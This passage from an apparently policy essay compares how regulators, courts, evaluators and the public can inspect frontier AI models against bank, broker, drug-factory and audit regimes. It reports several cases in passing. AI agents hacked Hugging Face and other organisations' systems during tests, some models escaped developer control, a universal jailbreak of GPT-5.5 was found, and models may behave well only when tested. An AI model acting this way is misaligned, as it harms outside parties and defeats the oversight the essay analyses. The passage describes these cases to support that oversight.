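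Most people will still see little of this material, though the Act entitles them to one document for each general-purpose model, a summary of its training content. Employees can also send evidence to the AI Office through a secure whistleblower channel, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Their employer does not have to confirm these reports, unlike some of what OpenAI's staff tell Apollo.

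The AI Office has some staff who can use these powers. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, it employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of whom have technical backgrounds. METR's study of research at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. A unit of 40 could manage several studies of that size, but it also has to handle every other developer and all the paperwork. The office is still working out how to do embedded evaluations, the deepest kind, and asks experts for advice on them in the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

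### Access standards in the Code of Practice

The Commission's own evaluations are meant for particular problems. For routine testing, the EU relies mainly on a Code of Practice, which developers can sign and follow to show that they comply with the Act. A developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance in another way.

Appendix 3.4 of the Code's safety chapter covers what evaluation teams need: qualified people, enough access to the model, information about it, computing power and time. Where appropriate, access can include activations, gradients and a version of the model with minimal safeguards. The same appendix gives a minimum of 20 business days for most evaluations. Appendix 3.5 also requires signatories to bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they searched early for qualified evaluators and found none.

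The Code's weak point is the word "appropriate", which it allows to mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. It doesn't describe the access that each would involve. Charnock and colleagues designed their three access levels (AL1 to AL3) partly to fill this gap. They match best practice to AL1, the state of the art to AL2 and more innovative methods to AL3. They suggest that AL1 might suit a minor update, AL2 a model with a significant jump in ability, and AL3 a case where the decision to release depends on the results.

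This is their interpretation, not the Commission's. If it is right, a developer could meet the lowest standard without letting anyone fine-tune the model or see its activations. When a standard is based on current practice, developers who all give little access also help keep it low.

Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, far short of 20 business days. That alone doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the Code, because other teams, including OpenAI's own, also tested the model. The AI Office could check by requesting the evaluation records, but the public has no power to request them.

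### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its powers within weeks of getting them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had demanded information from leading developers on cybersecurity, safety and copyright. She did not name the companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

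Two investigations became public in October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI over the agent that hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic over a model that broke into three other organisations' systems. Both companies had volunteered some documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). These requests are the clearest example so far of what a legal power adds, because an outside evaluator who finds a company's documents insufficient can only ask again.

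The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that one question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on models that had escaped their developers' control.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. So four months after the powers took effect, the Commission had questioned the two companies but had not examined their models.

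The assessment affects access as well as fines, because the Commission can evaluate a model for compliance only if the documents are insufficient. A developer that gives good answers could therefore prevent Commission staff from accessing the weights, unless the Commission relies on the separate ground of systemic risk.

If the Commission opens proceedings and reaches preliminary findings, the company gets at least 21 days to respond. The fine can reach 3% of its yearly sales. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before proceedings begin if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act.

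### The argument over research

Both incidents happened during tests, and the AI Act exempts much research and testing. Article 2(8), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. A separate exemption covers models made and used only for scientific research. The purpose is to support innovation and respect the freedom of science, according to a recital reproduced by the Future of Life Institute.

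Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not reach the two incidents. They rely on an exemption that covers only what happens before a model goes on sale, so their argument is strongest for an unreleased model used only in a test and weaker for one already on sale. Whether the Act applies could therefore depend on each model's status, and the companies hold most of the facts about that.

The Commission has at least three possible answers. First, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked real systems. However, the Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside a laboratory, which does not fit an accidental escape very well. Second, a developer that uses a model for its own work may have put it into service even if no customer can buy it. On that reading, the Act covers ordinary internal use but not the tests that come before it. Third, people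 familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This argument relies on the company's duties as a provider of advanced models rather than on the test itself, and seems the most promising of the three for models the company has released.

The exemption has a reasonable purpose, since researchers could hardly study a dangerous behaviour if every experiment had to meet the standards for a finished product. But under a broad reading, the Commission would have no power while developers test and use models that nobody else can prompt, which is when outsiders know least. A developer could also postpone scrutiny by keeping a model in-house.

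### State laws and federal bills in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires written disclosures. Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so readers of a risk report have a legal safeguard beyond the company's word. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can and keep the original for five years. This gives readers something like Apollo's meta-transparency, though no evaluator has seen the redacted passages.

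The law also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The definition has four parts:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
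- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

For this purpose, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

The Hugging Face attack did not trigger a mandatory report under these rules, as Goyal and colleagues point out. It injured nobody, and it began in a test. The fourth part reasonably excludes tests, since evaluators try to provoke deception and would otherwise have to report it whenever they succeeded. But an agent that breaks into another company's systems is no longer confined to the test. A definition that also covered unauthorised access to outside systems would have required a report in this case without burdening ordinary research.

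California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but the law gives the state no right to examine a model. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, so the public may see even mandatory reports only in an anonymised annual summary.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Like California's law, it does not cover weights or activations. An Illinois bill would add to both laws by requiring verification that companies follow their own safety policies, and the auditing institute AVERI endorsed it in April, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

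Congress has yet to pass a comparable law. Goyal and colleagues note that some federal proposals would require audits of frontier developers. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), dates from July 2026 and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January.

### The federal testing centre

The US government's testing centre, CAISI, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its agreements with developers are voluntary, so it can't require them to share weights, allow a longer test or agree to any test at all.

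The US centre for AI safety has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

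Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's leaders to report informally to the White House. Three senior officials were to move there, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be right, but outsiders could judge more easily if the centre were still publishing, because they could compare its findings with those of other evaluators.

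Britain's AI Security Institute has more money and experience, but it also lacks authority. When it tested GPT-5.5's safeguards in April, it found a universal jailbreak, which works on many kinds of request, in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. The institute could not properly test the final configuration before the model's release, and OpenAI did not have to wait for it to do so. Transformer concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. OpenAI also cited its own outside testers, but they could not stop the release either.

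### Evidence in court

A party to a lawsuit can demand records that the other side would not publish, as long as they are relevant to the case and the burden of producing them is proportionate. These demands can be extensive, as in the lawsuit The New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission.

OpenAI had to let the newspaper's lawyers and experts search its training data. They worked on two virtual machines provided by OpenAI, under a protective order limiting who may see the material and how they may use it. In November 2024 the lawyers told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching and that OpenAI's engineers had erased their work on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the original file names and folders, so the lawyers could not use it to show where the newspaper's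 articles had been used. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a settings change that the lawyers had requested. Even a legally compelled search can therefore depend on equipment controlled by the company being inspected.

The parties also disagreed about how much the Times could query the models. OpenAI wanted to cap the free queries at $15,000 of credits, while the Times estimated that it needed $800,000 worth. Goyal and colleagues recommend that audit rules cover data as well as access, and a cap on queries would have limited the data the Times could collect.

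The larger dispute was over chat logs. On 7 November 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge, ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations, chosen at random from about two years of use, with details that identify users removed. OpenAI argued that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case, and offered to search the sample and hand over the relevant conversations. Wang refused to reconsider, and Sidney Stein, the district judge, upheld the order in January 2026.

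A sample of this size can measure rare behaviour. If ChatGPT reproduced a Times article in one conversation in a million, the expected number in the sample would be

20,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 20

The actual count would usually fall within about √20, or 4.5, of the expected 20. With 20,000 conversations, the expected number would be 0.02, so the lawyers would almost certainly find nothing. The whole sample also matters because conversations without copied text can help show how people use ChatGPT, which bears on OpenAI's defence that its copying was fair use. If OpenAI had done the search, the newspaper would have had to trust OpenAI's choice of search terms.

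Academics have no comparable view of how people use a closed model, and they cannot see these logs. The protective order limits access to the lawyers and experts in the case, who may use the logs only for the lawsuit. Some findings may become public in court filings or at trial, unless the judge seals them or the case settles first. Users also benefit from this secrecy, because removing names does not always make a private conversation anonymous.

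Neither order gave the newspaper weights or activations. A judge could order a company to produce them if a party showed that it needed them, for example to prove that a model stores whole books. The work on Llama suggests that an expert could use them well, since a model's probabilities can reveal copied passages that ordinary prompting misses. Each side hires its own experts, so the judge doesn't need technical staff, but a plaintiff without a newspaper's budget may be unable to afford an expert.

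Prosecutors can compel evidence without waiting for a private lawsuit. In April 2026 Florida sent OpenAI criminal subpoenas after a man used ChatGPT to plan a mass shooting at Florida State University. As in a civil case, investigators can demand evidence relevant to the crime, which may include the gunman's conversations and OpenAI's response to them, but they can't use the subpoenas for a general audit of the model. Courts and prosecutors usually act after somebody has been harmed, while the Commission can ask questions before then.

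## How outsiders see a regulated firm, and how the two compare

By December 2026, the European Commission had had the power to evaluate AI models for four months but had not used it on OpenAI or Anthropic. American bank examiners use a comparable power on national banks every year or so, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. Outsiders still depend partly on what a regulated firm records and shows them, but the law gives the firm less choice about what to record and what to show.

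### A bank under examination

A national bank keeps its own books, and examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal regulator, check them. A law dating from 1864, now in the U.S. Code's *Bank Examinations* (2010), lets an examiner look into "all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers under oath. The OCC's *Examinations Overview* describes a full on-site review every 12 to 18 months, which covers the managers' competence, the quality of the loans and compliance with banking rules. Examiners also check whether the bank's computer systems produce valid and reliable records, since much of the review depends on those records.

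The bank also files a financial report four times a year, and at least three directors have to attest that it is correct. Under the U.S. Code (2020), making a false entry to deceive an examiner carries up to 30 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The Department of Justice's *False Entries* explains that the offence covers entries that someone deliberately makes to show what is untrue or doesn't exist, so prosecutors have to prove intent.

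The public can read the quarterly reports but not the examiners' findings. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) classes those findings as "confidential and privileged" and as the OCC's property, so a bank generally needs permission to release even its own results. If a bank has not acted on the OCC's recommendations within 120 days, the OCC can publish the report itself after giving 90 days' notice. The inspector therefore decides most of what stays secret, whereas in METR's study of Anthropic the company under inspection decided.

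The OCC (2026) argues that uncontrolled disclosure could cause bank runs and make both banks and examiners less candid. But secrecy can also harm depositors. Silicon Valley Bank, which the Federal Reserve supervised under similar rules, had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks. Because the findings were secret, its depositors learned of them only afterwards. Publishing them earlier might have forced the bank to fix its problems, or might only have started the run sooner. In August 2026 the OCC proposed letting banks share some findings without approval in six situations, such as merger talks, and conceded that the present rules hinder "government accountability". But these situations mainly involve business partners, so depositors would gain little.

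### Records that a broker has to create

A broker-dealer is a firm that trades securities for customers or for itself. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules require it to record every customer order, including the order's terms and the time it arrived. The firm must also list its trades each day and maintain a ledger for each account. It must keep the trade lists and ledgers for six years and its business messages for three. Its electronic archive must either prevent anyone from altering a record or keep a trail from which an inspector can reconstruct the original.

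SEC examiners can inspect these records at any time. FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, can also demand them, and can suspend or expel a member that refuses. An independent accountant audits the firm's annual financial report. A person who wilfully falsifies a required report can face up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million, and a firm can be fined up to $25 million. Customers get confirmations of their own trades, and anyone can look up the firm's balance sheet and its brokers' disciplinary history. Normally, only the firm and its inspectors see the order records.

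The law lists the records a broker must keep, so a missing record is an offence whatever it contained. In 2021 JPMorgan's brokerage arm paid the SEC $125 million after admitting that employees had for years discussed business by text message and WhatsApp on personal phones, which the firm did not archive. The SEC could punish this without knowing what the messages contained. But the duty doesn't guarantee complete records, since the firm broke it for years before paying. Anthropic's logs of suspicious requests were also missing when its biology safeguards were off on its contractor platforms for eleven months, whereas a broker would have committed a violation just by not having a log of orders.

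### Inspection of a drug factory

A drug maker has to keep a production record for every batch that names who carried out and who checked each significant step. The factory's quality unit then approves or rejects the batch. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can enter the factory at any reasonable time, after showing their credentials and a written notice, and examine the records, equipment and processes. They generally can't demand financial or pricing data. If the owner delays or refuses an inspection, the law treats the factory's drugs as adulterated, which makes it illegal to ship them between states.

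Inspectors can also take samples and test them, so they don't have to rely on the paperwork. The manufacturer must keep a reserve sample of each batch until a year after the batch expires, usually at least twice the amount needed for all the required tests. An investigator can then test last year's product even if the factory has since changed its process. California's AI law doesn't require developers to keep a copy of every model version they have served, although weights are easier to store than pills.

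Shipping adulterated drugs can bring up to a year in prison even without intent, and up to three years if the offender meant to defraud or mislead. A more general law, which covers both drug makers and AI developers, allows up to 20 years for falsifying a record to obstruct a federal agency. The FDA publishes its warning letters and the outcomes of many inspections after removing trade secrets, so patients can learn much more about a drug factory's faults than depositors can about a bank's.

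### Accounts, auditors and certificates

A publicly traded company also keeps its own accounts, and an outside auditor gives an opinion on its annual statements. The chief executive and the finance chief personally certify the annual and quarterly reports. Either one risks 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine for certifying a report they know breaks the rules, or 20 years and $5 million for doing so wilfully. The SEC can question what a company files and subpoena its records in an investigation. Anyone can read the reports, but not the auditor's working papers.

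Under section 404(b) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a large company's auditor must also report on management's assessment of the company's internal controls (Perry, Walsh and Zepralka, 2026, *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations*). These controls are the procedures that should stop a false figure from reaching the accounts, such as a rule that the employee who approves a payment can't also record it. The auditor therefore examines both the numbers and how the company produces them. METR's review of Anthropic's argument about misalignment had no equivalent check, because METR saw the internal report but not the logs and tests behind it.

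### Wirecard and Volkswagen

Firms write most of the records that outsiders inspect, and often pay the inspectors too. A company pays its auditor and can replace it. Banks fund the OCC's examiners through fees, but they can't choose their examiners or refuse to pay. Examiners who work inside the largest banks may also get too close to the managers and overlook unsafe behaviour, according to a study for the OCC described in American Banker's *Examiners in residence should be pulled out of megabanks*. AI evaluators who work in a developer's offices run the same risk, and have less authority than bank examiners to offset it.

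The German payments company Wirecard shows how badly an audit can fail. For years its accounts included large sums supposedly held in trust at Asian banks. Its auditor, EY, approved the accounts, and for some of the money it relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking the bank directly. In June 2020 EY refused to sign the latest accounts because it could not confirm €1.9 billion. Two banks in the Philippines said the documents naming them were false, and Wirecard admitted that the money probably did not exist. It filed for insolvency a week after EY's refusal became public. Journalists at the Financial Times had questioned the accounts long before, and Germany's financial regulator had responded by filing a criminal complaint against two of them. Auditors, the regulator and the law all failed for years, and asking someone outside the company who had no reason to support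 its story finally exposed the fraud.

Tests of Volkswagen's cars exposed its fraud. In spring 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, drove diesel cars on ordinary roads in California with measuring equipment attached to the exhaust. In May 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed the official laboratory test. Their software recognised that test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test.

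The researchers could test the cars without Volkswagen's records or permission, as long as they used a method the software didn't recognise. They could show that the cars behaved differently on the road, but not why. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after American regulators refused to approve its next diesel models without a proper explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic don't need such approval to release a model in the United States, so an outsider who finds that one of their models behaves well only in tests can publish the result but may never get an explanation.

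### Six conditions and four kinds of outsider

The table compares a regulated American firm with a closed frontier model. For the firm, the contracted evaluator is its auditor.

| Condition | | Public | Contracted evaluator | Regulator | Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possession | Firm | Published reports; the product | Books, staff, confirmations from banks | Books, premises, staff; drug samples | Relevant records and testimony |
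| | Model | Prompts and replies | Whatever the developer agrees to | EU: weights on request; US: by agreement | Relevant records; so far training data and chat logs |
| Duty to keep records | Firm | Regular financial reports | Accounts and the evidence behind them | Specified records for fixed periods | The same records, plus anything relevant to an expected lawsuit |
| | Model | Safety framework and release reports in California; training summary in the EU | Only what the contract requires | Technical documents in the EU; reports in California | Anything relevant to an expected lawsuit |
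| Power to compel | Firm | None | None, but can refuse to sign | Yes, without suspecting an offence | Yes |
| | Model | None | None, and the developer can release anyway | EU: yes, on certain grounds; US federal testing centre: none | Yes |
| Competence to read | Firm | Many analysts and journalists | A licensed profession with shared standards | Thousands of examiners | Experienced experts |
| | Model | Can judge replies | A few small groups with immature tools | About 40 safety staff in the EU | Few experts and few precedents |
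| Identity with what operates in the world | Firm | Can test the product | Can count stock and ask banks | Can test samples and compare records | Can question witnesses |
| | Model | Tests the live product but can't confirm which model replies | Rarely able to confirm it | EU: can ask to inspect the live system | Logs show past replies |
| Freedom to publish | Firm | Yes | A short opinion; working papers stay private | Varies: bank findings secret, drug warnings public | Mostly, unless the judge seals the evidence |
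| | Model | Yes, but some tests break the terms of use | Developer may redact | EU: can overrule claims of secrecy | The same rules as for a firm |

Members of the public get more standardised information about a regulated firm than about an AI model. Two banks' quarterly reports use the same categories, whereas two developers may run different tests and describe them differently. But anyone with a chatbot account can send the chatbot thousands of questions, while a depositor can't experiment on a bank's loan committee. A chatbot is more like Volkswagen's cars in that outsiders can test it. But a car's owner can keep it and measure it again next year, whereas OpenAI can change or withdraw a model and close a tester's account.

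The difference is larger for contracted evaluators, mainly because their refusal to give an opinion has less effect than an auditor's. EY's refusal brought down Wirecard within days. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 for lack of time, and Anthropic released the model anyway. Companies have to publish audited accounts, so investors are alarmed when an auditor doesn't sign, but nobody expects a particular evaluator to approve a model. METR does have one advantage over an auditor, because it takes no payment from the companies it studies.

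How much an AI regulator can see, compared with a bank examiner, differs between Europe and the US. In Europe, the Commission's formal powers may go further than a bank examiner's, since it can formally request the weights and alter a running system. However, it needs specific grounds to evaluate a model, while the OCC's examiners visit banks on a schedule. According to its *Examinations* page, the OCC has more than 2,000 examiners. That is about 50 times the number of safety staff at the Commission's AI Office. Bank examiners also know what a sound loan file looks like, but nobody yet knows what a sound set of weights looks like. In the US, the federal testing centre can only ask developers for access.

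Courts have much the same power over AI developers and regulated firms, since a judge can order either to produce relevant evidence. But few experts can explain a model's internals, and courts have no settled standard for judging their explanations. This is mainly a problem when the evidence is a file of activations, since a jury can read a chat log.

### Experiments and testimony

The best argument that a model is more open than a regulated firm is based on what an investigator can do after getting access. Suppose a regulator suspects that a lender treats some applicants worse because of their names. If loan officers make the decisions, the regulator has to compare different applicants. If the lender approves 60% of one group and 55% of an otherwise similar group, the regulator needs about 1,530 applicants from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, according to the formula used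 earlier for detecting a substituted model. It also has to show that the groups are otherwise similar.

If a model makes the decisions, the regulator can submit each application twice and change only the name, as in the loan example at the start. If the name alters one decision in 20, testing 59 applications this way gives a 95% chance of finding at least one changed decision (1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95). Even a single changed decision shows that the name made the difference if it recurs when the regulator submits the pair again. Loan officers can't forget an applicant and decide again, and a firm under investigation may start treating people better. With a model, a second investigator with the same access can repeat the whole test.

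Weights can also contain facts that nobody wrote down. Cooper and colleagues did not need to see any of Meta's documents to show that Llama 3.1 70B had stored most of a Harry Potter book. An accountant who searches a company's files can find only what someone recorded, or signs that a record is missing.

The first argument that a firm is easier to inspect than a model is that its records can explain people's decisions. An email that reads "ship it anyway" may show who knew about a fault, when they knew and why they ignored it, whereas weights contain no such account of the people who trained them. Investigators can read the email without new interpretation methods, question its author under oath and compare the two accounts. Other parties also hold matching records. A payment should appear in the books of both the payer and the recipient, so a thorough fraud needs accomplices or forged documents.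 Customers of a closed model keep some of its replies, but nobody outside the developer has a matching record of the activations that produced them.

Courts and regulators have also had more than a century to learn how firms cheat, and many of the duties exist because of a particular scandal. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, after frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Some firms still falsify their records, as Wirecard did, but because of this history they know it is a crime. A developer that gives an evaluator an unrepresentative checkpoint may be breaking only a contract, unless it is misleading a government agency or its investors.

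The two cases involve partly different questions. Experiments are better for learning what a system does under given conditions, and records are better for learning what people knew and decided. An outsider investigating an AI company may need both, because the company also has emails, board minutes, test logs and accounts. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents raises both kinds of question: what made the agents attack, and whether anyone at OpenAI had been warned.

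### Anthropic as a public company

Anthropic has recently taken on many of the duties of an ordinary public company. It confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC in June 2026, and a version became public in October. Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that the SEC had declared the statement effective and that the company had priced 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of about $81 billion. Investors who bought the shares can sue if the statement contained an important falsehood or omission, while readers of a system card have no comparable remedy. The company may have to pay those investors even if the mistake was honest.

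Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the risk section of Anthropic's S-1 runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing still plays down the danger, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary problem.

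Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, makes the more basic objection that the filing covers harms that might cost Anthropic's shareholders money but leaves out much of the harm its products could do to other people. For example, it mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of skills among people who use AI. Chakravorti wants the company to publish a separate statement of risks to the public. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must report periodically under Delaware law on how it has served the people its conduct affects, but Chakravorti finds that its disclosures so far describe its efforts more than the results.

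Securities law follows the same principle. A company has to disclose what would matter to a reasonable investor, and rare deception of users by a model might not qualify if it didn't threaten sales or risk a lawsuit. The auditor checks the accounts but doesn't test the model. Investors do care about computing power, and Mowshowitz infers from the filing that Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on it. That figure doesn't show how much of the computing power goes to safety, which METR had planned to check before Anthropic dropped that part of the study.

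Other developers' experience suggests that going public will not by itself make Anthropic's models much easier to understand. Google, Amazon and Meta had been public for years when the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored them, yet they fell into the same middle group as Anthropic and OpenAI, which were then private. The more useful change may be legal protection for employees. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects staff of public companies from retaliation if they report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. An Anthropic researcher who believes the company has misled investors about a danger now has that protection, but it probably would not cover a safety warning given only to an evaluator such as METR.

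Some of the new duties may soon become lighter. Perry and colleagues describe an SEC proposal from May under which no company would face the full requirements until it had filed reports for 60 months. Even then, the requirements would apply only to companies with at least $2 billion of shares held by outside investors. Anthropic's offering alone was about 40 times that threshold, but the company would still be exempt until late 2031 because it is new. Under the current rules, a company this large gets about a year. During the exemption, Anthropic would not need an auditor's report on its internal controls and could leave risk factors out of its annual and quarterly reports. The SEC has also proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of quarterly. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026), professors say the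 SEC overstates the benefits of this change.

The SEC argues that lighter rules would persuade more companies to go public, which would leave investors better informed than if those companies had stayed private. That argument could apply to other AI developers. But the SEC also accepts that auditors' reports on internal controls improve financial statements. The law professor Georgiev (2026) objects that about 81% of the companies analysed would get the lighter rules by default. Anthropic might keep publishing its warnings anyway, because a company that has described a risk is harder to sue when the risk comes true. That would be voluntary, though, as most of what it publishes about its models already is.
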